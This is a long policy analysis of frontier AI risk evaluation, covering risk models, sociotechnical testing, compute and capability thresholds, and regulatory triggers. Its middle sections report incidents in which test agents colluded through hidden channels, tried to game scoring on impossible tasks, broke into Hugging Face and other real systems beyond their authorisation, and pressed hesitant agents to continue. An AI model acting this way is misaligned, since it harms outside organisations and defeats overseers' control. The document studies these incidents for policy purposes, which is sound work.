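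More controversially, they advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for every risk. Loss of control has a complicated chain of causes, so the evidence for it may look weak even if it is as dangerous as a simpler risk. This is true, but the evidence for an imaginary danger with a complicated chain of causes would also look weak. A lower standard is easier to defend for requiring incident reports than for imposing a ban.

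### From a capability to a risk

Even a perfectly valid test would measure only what a model can do. Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that capability results alone are not a measure of risk, and that developers have little guidance on combining them with other evidence.

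To predict harm from test results, analysts also need a risk model, which sets out step by step how a capability could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers routinely build such models, working back from an accident to its possible causes or forward from a fault to its possible effects. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method for AI, which breaks a few representative scenarios into sequences of events. Analysts estimate how often each event would happen without AI, use test results to estimate how much AI changes this, and combine the estimates. Researchers have applied the method to nine cyber risks.

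Here is a simplified version for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. All the figures are invented. Criminals target 1,000 small firms a year. They get into 20% of the networks, take control of 10% of those, and half of the firms they control have no usable backups and pay. That makes ten payments of $200,000 each, for an annual loss of $2 million.

Now a new model scores well on a network range like AISI's, which measures only the step from getting in to taking control. Three analysts could interpret the same score in different ways:

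| Assumption about the real world | Payments per year | Extra loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders stop most of the new attacks, so control rises from 10% to 15% | 15 | $1 million |
| The range is realistic, so control rises from 10% to 30% | 30 | $4 million |
| The range is realistic, and easier attacks tempt criminals to target 3,000 firms | 90 | $16 million |

The highest estimate is 16 times the lowest, and a more precise range score would not narrow the difference much. The analysts need to know how well small firms detect intruders and how criminals respond to better tools. Police, insurers and security companies are more likely to have this information than the people who test models.

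Rare catastrophes have few or no past cases to count, so analysts have to ask experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found that language models made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. This is plausible because skill is only one of several things an attacker needs, and laboratory accidents can also cause outbreaks. But the prediction is only a judgement, and similar forecasters had overestimated success in the 2025 trial.

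The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have followed the group. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the new estimates are more accurate.

How to express the result is another open problem. The EU's Code of Practice accepts a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against severity, or a probability distribution. A single number is easy to compare with a limit, but it can hide that the analysts guessed most of the inputs. In the ransomware example, "between $1 million and $16 million, depending mainly on how criminals respond" is more useful than an average of the three estimates. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to put on any scale.

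Comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones, as ordinary risk management does, could gradually improve these estimates. An AI developer could publish its forecast of misuse before releasing a model and report a year later how much it had found. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the necessary records of use and harm are mostly voluntary, incomplete and hard to combine. Today, a developer could often check its forecast only against the misuse it had happened to detect.

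## Risks that testing a single model before release does not reach

A test can measure a model accurately and still miss the cause of a harm. The harm may depend on who uses the model and where, or build up slowly across many users and companies. It may arise only when many AI agents interact, or happen before the developer releases the model.

### Who uses the model, and where

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people will use it. The essay is mainly about misuse. A model usually receives only the request, and whether the request is harmful often depends on information it does not contain.

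Suppose a developer trains a model never to write anything false, and the model passes every test of this. Someone who wants to discourage vaccination can still ask it for accurate summaries of news stories about side effects and add misleading comments himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. The developer's test result would be correct, but it would provide little evidence about this harm.

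Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. A developer can still make the model refuse to generate any nude images, because this blocks far fewer legitimate uses than trying to stop phishing by refusing to write emails.

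Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider testing or training models useless. They argue that people can misuse any model, so testers should stop asking whether misuse is possible and find out what new things attackers can do with the model, to help others prepare.

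One proposal is to put outsiders in charge of building the most powerful hacking systems they can to test for dangers. A developer that does this itself might discover a danger it cannot prevent, which gives it a reason not to look. Developers have since published some unwelcome results, as OpenAI did when it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, so this reason does not always stop them. But outsiders cannot tell which tests a company chose not to run.

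Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed testing the setting as well as the model. They worked at Google DeepMind and borrowed the idea from safety engineering, which had moved from checking each component separately to studying how components and people affect one another. They divide evaluation into three layers, shown here for misinformation:

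- Capability: how often does the model make factual errors?
- Human interaction: do people believe the errors? The answer depends on who is using the product and whether it labels AI-generated content clearly.
- Systemic impact: do the errors change what the public knows, or how far people trust the news? This depends partly on whether a country has fact-checkers and other reliable sources.

A model can do well on capability tests but badly on tests of human interaction. If 1% of its answers are wrong and users believe 90% of those, it misleads them in 0.9% of cases. A less accurate model that is wrong 5% of the time misleads them in only 0.5% of cases if they check its work and believe 10% of the errors. The laboratory trial with novices also tested human interaction, and its result would have been hard to predict from the models' virology scores.

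Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of by October 2023 and found few that tested human interaction or systemic impact. Three-quarters covered only text, and none covered video, although one set of experiments had found that people believe false information more readily when they see it in a video.

### Effects that build up across users and firms

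Suppose ten employers each use a different model to screen job applications, and each model wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If their mistakes are unrelated, a good candidate who applies to all ten has a one in ten billion chance of being turned away everywhere. If all ten employers use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 10%. Testing any one of these models would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

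Weidinger and colleagues mention a similar concern about "algorithmic monocultures", in which research and creative work become more alike because so many people use the same systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) extends the concern to essential institutions, which might fail at the same time if they depend on the same models. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not estimate how likely such failures are.

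Effects on jobs also depend on more than the model. A test might show that a model can draft a contract in a minute, but not whether law firms will then employ fewer junior lawyers, or lower their prices and attract enough new clients to keep them all busy.

Other effects are too small to notice in any one person. A chatbot that changed the political opinion of one user in a hundred would change 100,000 people's opinions if it had ten million users. If opinion was evenly divided to begin with, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group of an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect.

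### Agents that work together

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym on several models. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

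The incident began with tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that made no progress looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had done so. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The program did not check how agents obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

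The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports that none of this affected its customers.

A test of one agent at a time would have missed much of this behaviour. METR found that the agents reached some goals together that none could have reached alone, often because an agent risked failing its own task to get information for the others. They also influenced one another. One agent's reasoning recognised that its task did not authorise an attack on Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. In a test without other agents, it might have looked well behaved. (Some agents read the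 messages and declined to join.)

Rare behaviour that a small test would probably miss is likely to appear somewhere among tens of thousands of agents, and it can then spread quickly. In the OpenAI case, more than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message.

An ordinary test could still have given some warning of the attack. METR had found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, and Sol took part in the attack, although another model did most of it. The June result did not show that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to cheat.

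METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and studied mainly the week from 7 to 13 July. The records were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

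### Harm before release

The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A law that required testing only before release would not have applied to it.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR warned that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue a goal that nobody intended, even during training. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, because the main danger is to the customer, but researchers who study dangerous germs have to take precautions long before anyone sells a product. METR thinks the same should apply to developers of the most powerful models.

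In early 2026 METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using agents internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. The July attack did not quite fit this definition because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but the company did not discover what they had done to Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

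The tests themselves created some of the danger, because OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards, as is normal in such tests. After the attack, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Hugging Face therefore lacked protection that OpenAI's customers had.

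OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The earliest incidents were in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The models mostly treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise, which is the reverse of evaluation awareness.

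In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate reflects both the models' tendencies and how often the environment was faulty. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training.

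Even so, the models differed. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had identified the target as real in its reasoning. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. But the incidents fit Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 concession that their argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. Better isolation would have prevented all three breaches, and a better-behaved model would have limited the damage when the isolation failed.

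### What a check at release would have missed

OpenAI had two months to notice the problem before its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity made part of OpenAI's research system unavailable. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the break-in happened four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these incidents as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

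ExploitGym was already an early test, so running it earlier would not have solved the problem. METR recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before companies use them widely internally, and California's advisers want independent testing throughout development. Both proposals would cover models that never reach the public. But they would also mean more tests of powerful models with their safeguards off, so the tests would need secure environments and someone watching who has the authority to stop them.

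OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack, and staff had decided against stopping a run after the alert in June. Under its new rules, staff are also expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

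OpenAI also paused part of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the day it found the first signs of a problem.

Testing before release is still useful. METR calls it probably necessary, because it can prevent harm by outside users, such as criminals who would use a model for cyberattacks. Passing such a test shows much less about the risk from a developer's own laboratory than about the risk from its customers.

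### Studying these risks by other means

Supporters of evidence-based policy can reply that most of these risks can still be measured, just not by testing one model. Incident reports are the clearest example of another method. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic learned from the report where to look for incidents of its own. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three of its incidents by 24 July, although the first had gone unnoticed since April.

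Public databases can help people compare incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records the cause, the number of victims and the company's response. AI wrote the summary, so a researcher would want to check it against Anthropic's own account. A database also cannot include what nobody has disclosed. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish as much detail as it did.

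Usage data can reveal misuse that is not apparent from a single request. A company that reviews hundreds of requests from one account has far more context than a model answering one of them, and once a disinformation campaign appears, the company may be able to tell what an earlier request was for. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want anyone who hosts a model, including an open-weight one, to monitor misuse and report on it. Such monitoring would not cover people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

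Field experiments can show how people use a model at work. A hospital could introduce a diagnostic assistant on some wards a few months before the others and compare the patients' outcomes. Experiments are less reliable for measuring effects on a whole economy. Suppose ten of twenty law firms receive a model, and each adds five jobs by taking clients from the other ten firms, which each lose five. The experiment would show a difference of ten jobs per firm between the two groups, although total employment had not changed.

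Researchers can also test many agents together. For example, they could give hundreds of agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment, leave them a way to communicate, and count how many use it to cheat. OpenAI has already built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. Such tests are expensive and need very good isolation, and agents that recognise the test may behave differently. A developer also has only its own agents to test with, so it could learn little about how they would behave among competitors' agents.

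### What remains hard to see in time

Slow effects on society are the hardest to measure before they matter. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that economies and public debate are complicated and noisy, and that a system's direct effects may be unknown until people are using it. Until then, researchers can only make forecasts or study similar technologies. Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers also have no comparable group of non-users to study. A government can prepare by collecting good statistics on jobs and public trust now, since it can't collect this baseline later.

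Incident reports can come too late to stop a fast attack. This attack ended about three days after the agents found exposed Hugging Face login details. A report due within 15 days, as California's law requires for most serious incidents, would help other companies but not the victim. Only automatic monitoring or a person ready to intervene could have stopped the attack once it began.

Outsiders have difficulty seeing what happens inside a company, whether it happens quickly or slowly. METR's researchers learned what the agents had done because OpenAI invited them in. If an employee secretly used an unreleased model for his own purposes, or a thief copied its files without setting off an alarm, there might be no victim to complain and no record for an investigator to request. Incident reports would not help until the company found out. For these risks, the available evidence is mostly about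 precautions, such as whether a hired team of hackers can steal the files and whether the company keeps a log of who uses the model.

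## When does a capability warrant action?

Officials usually have to decide what to do about a model before they know whether it is dangerous, so they need to know how likely harm must be to justify the burden a measure imposes.

If they do nothing, the average loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by the damage it would do. If they act, they pay for the measure whether or not the model would have hurt anyone. Acting is therefore worthwhile when:

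probability of harm > cost of acting ÷ loss prevented

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 units. Officials should then act if they think the harm is more than 2% likely. If the measure would prevent only half the loss, the break-even point rises to 4%.

The rule does not require an exact probability. If the break-even point is below 5%, an official who puts the probability of harm at 5% and a colleague who puts it at 40% should both act. They would disagree about what to do only if the break-even point lay between their estimates. This is often the case with AI, because people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude.

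A government that follows the rule will often look foolish, even though each decision is reasonable. If it acts on fifty separate 2% risks, it will on average prevent one disaster and burden people needlessly 49 times, so most of the companies involved will experience only a false alarm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat the balance between false alarms and missed dangers as a value judgement, which somebody has to make before setting a threshold.

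### When a test can change the decision

Suppose 5% of 1,000 similar models are dangerous. The break-even point is still 2%, so without a test, officials should act on all of them. They then get a test that detects 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that a model in this row is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 35 | 190 | 16% |
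| Test passes the model | 15 | 760 | 1.9% |

A pass brings the probability just below 2%, so officials need not act on models that pass. If the test detected only 60% of dangerous models, a model that passed would still have a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. Officials should then act whatever the result, so the test would not affect their decision. In this example, a test has to detect about 69% of dangerous models to affect it.

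Even the 70% test is worth very little. Acting on all 1,000 models costs 1,000. Acting only on the 225 flagged models costs 225, but the 15 dangerous models that the test missed cause 750 in damage, for a total of 975. The test saves 25, or 0.025 per model, so a government that paid more than 0.025 per model to run it would lose money. A test that detected 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones would reduce the total to 390. Improving a mediocre test can therefore be worth far more than running it on more models.

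The value of a test also depends on what people believed beforehand. The 70% test can change the decision only for someone who starts with a probability between about 0.6% and 5.2%. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% would be at about 0.35% after a bad result and would still not act. Someone who starts at 30% would be at about 14% after a good result and would still act. Both have taken the result into account, but the test is too weak to move them across the break-even point. People who want to wait for evidence and people who want to act now may therefore still disagree after many test results. To settle the dispute, they would need a much better test, or several tests with different weaknesses.

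A test that cannot change whether officials act may still help them choose what to do. For example, if a model does badly at biology and well at hacking, a developer can spend its money on cyber safeguards.

### Allowing for the time a measure takes

A measure can take years to take effect after officials choose it, a delay the discussion so far has left out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that AI "is advancing at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly". In Illinois, the first audits under SB 315 come about 18 months after its signing.

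If ability doubles every *D* months and a measure takes *L* months to work, ability grows in the meantime by a factor of:

2^(*L*/*D*)

A capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 23 during an 18-month delay, and one that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 6. The trigger for action has to be below the danger point by at least that factor.

Measured doubling times vary widely. METR and AISI both track the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The METR figures below come from its January 2026 update, and the AISI figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026.

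| Measurement | Doubling time | Factor for an 18-month measure | Factor for a three-month measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 7 | 1.4 |
| METR, software tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 18 | 1.6 |
| METR, software tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 71 | 2.0 |
| AISI, hacking tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 5 | 1.3 |
| AISI, hacking tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 14 | 1.6 |

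Four months is a reasonable middle estimate for recent progress. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included, and Anthropic gave roughly four months in June 2026. But in AISI's hacking tests, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either of AISI's earlier trends predicted, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, so its January figures may be slightly off.

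A longer delay magnifies any error in the doubling time. For a three-month measure, the factor is 2 or less in every row of the table, but for an 18-month measure it ranges from 5 to 71. A government that chose the wrong doubling time for an 18-month measure could set its trigger more than a year too early or too late.

### What doubling times leave out

A time horizon is a poor proxy for danger. In a note on the measure's limitations, a METR researcher who helped develop it warns that it is imprecise (METR, 2026). METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 14 months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

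The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found that it was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks. A trigger based on software tasks could therefore come far too early for a danger that depends on visual skill, or too late for one that requires only good advice. Harm is also not proportional to the horizon. In a simulated network attack, a model that completes 31 of 32 steps still fails to take over the network, but a small further gain could be enough for it to succeed.

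AISI cautions that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. Only six of the tasks it used to estimate its trend take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI also caps the amount of text a model can use on each task, because without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap makes models comparable, but the results understate what they can do.

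A hypothetical danger point shows how difficult this is in practice. Suppose officials decided that a model would become dangerous once it could do a month of expert work, about 167 hours, and that their countermeasure would take 18 months. If the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months, officials should have started when models reached about 7 hours. They would already have been late by June 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 11 hours on the lowest of METR's three estimates, none of which METR considered robust. If the doubling took seven months, they should start at about 28 hours, but METR could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the tasks it was then using, so officials would have been unable to tell whether models had reached that point.

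Besides improving their forecasts, governments can prepare the measure in advance. If a government has already written the rules and hired the inspectors, and needs only three months to put the rules into force, it can set the trigger a factor of 1.7 below the danger point instead of a factor of 23. Officials then have another 15 months to learn whether the danger is real.

The other is to slow the doubling. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). If each generation of models doubled ability and took four months to build, a three-month wait would stretch the doubling time to seven months, and ability would grow 6-fold in 18 months instead of 23-fold. The real effect would probably be smaller,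 since developers could keep using older models during the wait. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version itself, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Computing power as a trigger

A trigger also has to be measurable in time to act. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. About a thousand Nvidia A100 chips would have to run at full speed for a year to reach the EU figure. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, US bills often copy the higher figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order, whereas the EU can also designate smaller models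 individually.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this kind of trigger because a developer can estimate the compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure. A compute threshold also spares most small developers, since large amounts of compute are expensive. But Heim and Koessler would use it only as an initial filter, to decide which models developers must report and test. The test results would then help determine which safeguards a model needs.

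In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Hooker (2024) calls existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail". She points out that no government has justified its choice of number, and that better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. For example, a version of the model Aya 23 easily outperforms BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small model can still use a lot of training compute if it learns from more data. Her broader point still holds, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer can stay below a threshold and achieve similar abilities by training a model on the outputs of one that required more compute.

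A model can also become more capable when its user uses more computing power on each answer, which training thresholds don't count. Regulators could count that power too, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) objects that the threshold would then depend on how the model is used as well as on the model itself. The paper also notes that an older model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computing power, which would limit these gains.

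A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and 81 the higher American one. Hooker therefore proposes a threshold that moves to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, and a risk index that combines several measures of performance. A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a company starting a training run would not know whether the rules would apply to its model. And if most new models became dangerous, a rule that covered only the top few per cent would miss the rest.

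Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what compute thresholds are for. Casper and colleagues add that cost and compute may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. Hooker's objections are strong against using compute to decide what a company may release, but much weaker against using it to decide which companies to ask for a report, where a mistake does little harm.

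### Capability, estimated risk and observed harm

Koessler and colleagues would make capability the main trigger for safeguards, since it is a better guide to risk than compute and easier to measure than the risk itself. But they criticise companies for mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it is to do so. Karnofsky's example threshold, for instance, specifies how much a model helps a novice but not how many novices would try.

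A risk threshold avoids this problem by limiting the likelihood of a given harm. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the annual risk that a plant kills a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, regulators typically expect an operator to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

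With limits like these, governments could compare dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, and let companies find the cheapest safeguard. But the risks are hard to measure. If a regulator accepted at most one extra biological attack per thousand years from a model, and ten groups attempted an attack each year, the model could raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.01 percentage points. No affordable uplift trial could detect an increase that small, since the 2025 laboratory trial would have needed about 600 people to reliably detect even a doubling.

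Koessler and colleagues also worry that companies will produce artificially low risk estimates if a high one would stop a launch. Neither companies nor governments have all the information, since companies know what their models can do and governments know more about who might attack. For now, they recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should eventually define the acceptable risk, because the public bears it. Regulators in other industries differ widely on what is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the likelihood they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

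A risk threshold also needs a baseline of existing risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company includes its competitors' expected models in that baseline, they may all behave recklessly because each expects the others to.

Observed harm is the hardest trigger for action to dispute, but also the slowest. It works well for frequent, limited harms such as fraud, where a regulator can learn from the first hundred cases and compensate the victims. A regulator that waits for a catastrophe will act too late to prevent the first one. If officials then need 18 months to respond, models may be 23 times as capable by the time the measure takes effect.

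Near misses are more useful triggers for action than deadly disasters because they provide real evidence with less harm. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, but it showed that agents could break into a company without anyone telling them to. A government could decide in advance that an incident of this kind would trigger security inspections, without waiting for deaths.

### The high bar in Anthropic's draft bill

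Anthropic has proposed a trigger for the most drastic measure, a government order to block a model. The company privately gave members of Congress a draft bill, which the press first reported in October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, the government could block a model's release or use only if several conditions held:

- There is a foreseeable risk that, in the near term, the model will cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
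- The danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department asks a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the judge agrees. No other federal agency could suspend it.

These amounts of harm are typical of US bills, all of which currently define catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS. The threshold is high mainly because the risk has to be near-term. In June, Anthropic suggested letting governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

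A risk can be worth acting on even if it does not count as near-term. If blocking a model costs the public $100 million and the disaster would cost $1 billion, blocking is worthwhile on average when the probability of disaster is above 10%. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the threshold is 0.1%. A judge might well decide that a 0.1% chance is not a foreseeable, near-term risk. Uncertain test results would probably not meet that standard either. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that a model was dangerous, a reason that would be unlikely to persuade a judge under the draft bill.

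There is still a good argument for a high bar. Hospitals, businesses and researchers may depend on the model, and a government could use a looser power to punish a company it disliked. The delay could also be short, because outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If the whole process took two weeks and ability doubled every four months, ability would grow by only about 9% in the meantime. But a court order can't recall a model whose weights are already public, and waiting for one leaves too little time to build protections that take years, such as better security in hospitals.

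Baker Botts notes that no incident that AI companies have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The condition concerns risk, so a government could act before such losses occurred, but it would need convincing evidence that they were close.

The bill sets a much lower bar for other duties. The largest developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents even if no one had shown that a model was dangerous. This fits the expected-loss rule, because those duties cost much less than blocking a product. But the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it could weaken these duties in states with stricter rules. Anthropic would be subject to the bill, so it has an interest in where the bar is set.

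On 30 November, Amodei publicly proposed a lower bar. Under his proposal, InfoCom reports, the government could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. On this description, the government would not have to prove that a disaster was near. Representative Greg Casar found the proposal inadequate and called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

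### Why cheap, reversible measures can start earlier

The less a measure costs and the more of the loss it prevents, the lower the probability at which it becomes worthwhile. A reporting duty that costs 0.01 and would prevent a tenth of the loss of 50 breaks even at a probability of 0.2%, a tenth of the figure for the block that costs 1. If the duty would prevent only 1% of the loss, it would break even at 2%, the same as the block.

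Some measures are worthwhile even if the danger from AI never appears. AISI urges organisations to invest in basic security now. If a hospital's new security system pays for itself by keeping out human hackers, the hospital can justify it without estimating the chance of an AI attack.

The bar for action is lower still when a restriction is reversible, because officials can lift it once they learn that the model is safe. Take a restriction that costs 1 a year and would prevent a loss of 50 if the model is dangerous. If a legislature locks it in for ten years, it costs 10, so the danger has to be at least 20% likely to justify it. Suppose instead that a reliable test will be ready after one year, and the government will lift the restriction if the model passes. The restriction then costs 1 for the first year and another 9 only if the model turns out to be dangerous, so it is justified if the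 danger is at least about 2.4% likely.

This benefit depends on the test being completed and on the government keeping its word. Anthropic's long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and a restriction that stays in place until there is a conclusive result could become permanent by default. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, but want them to be removable if they prove unnecessary. Even a short restriction may do lasting damage, for instance to a small company that runs out of money before regulators clear its only product.

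Inaction can also have irreversible effects. If a developer waits three months for testers to finish before publishing a model's weights, it can't recover those three months of use, but it can still decide to withhold the weights, which it couldn't do after publishing them.

Anthropic has made a reversible choice of this kind by delaying training its next model for at least six weeks to improve security, The National reports. It can start in January if it is satisfied or extend the delay if it isn't. The company did not have to show that the model would be dangerous, which would be impossible before training it.

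The most valuable cheap measures may be those that shorten the lead time for expensive ones. If a block costs 1 and takes 18 months to impose, and preparing an emergency procedure costs 0.1 and cuts that delay to three months, officials can wait 15 months longer before deciding whether to impose the block. A sceptic could support the preparation for that reason alone, because more time to gather evidence means fewer needless blocks.

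## Have evaluation results changed government policy?

The Trump administration took office opposed to AI regulation, but in 2026 it began reviewing some AI models before release. Findings about models' hacking skills seem to have been an important reason. It is harder to tell how much any particular test mattered, because the government has published few of its own results and the main order on the subject doesn't cite any. Officials were also receiving several kinds of evidence at once, including tests by independent institutes, companies' claims about their own models and, from July, reports of AI agents breaking into real systems.

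### Mythos and the testing agreements

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting a large number, but software makers could check each flaw reported to them. AISI added independent evidence with a test in which the model took over a simulated company network.

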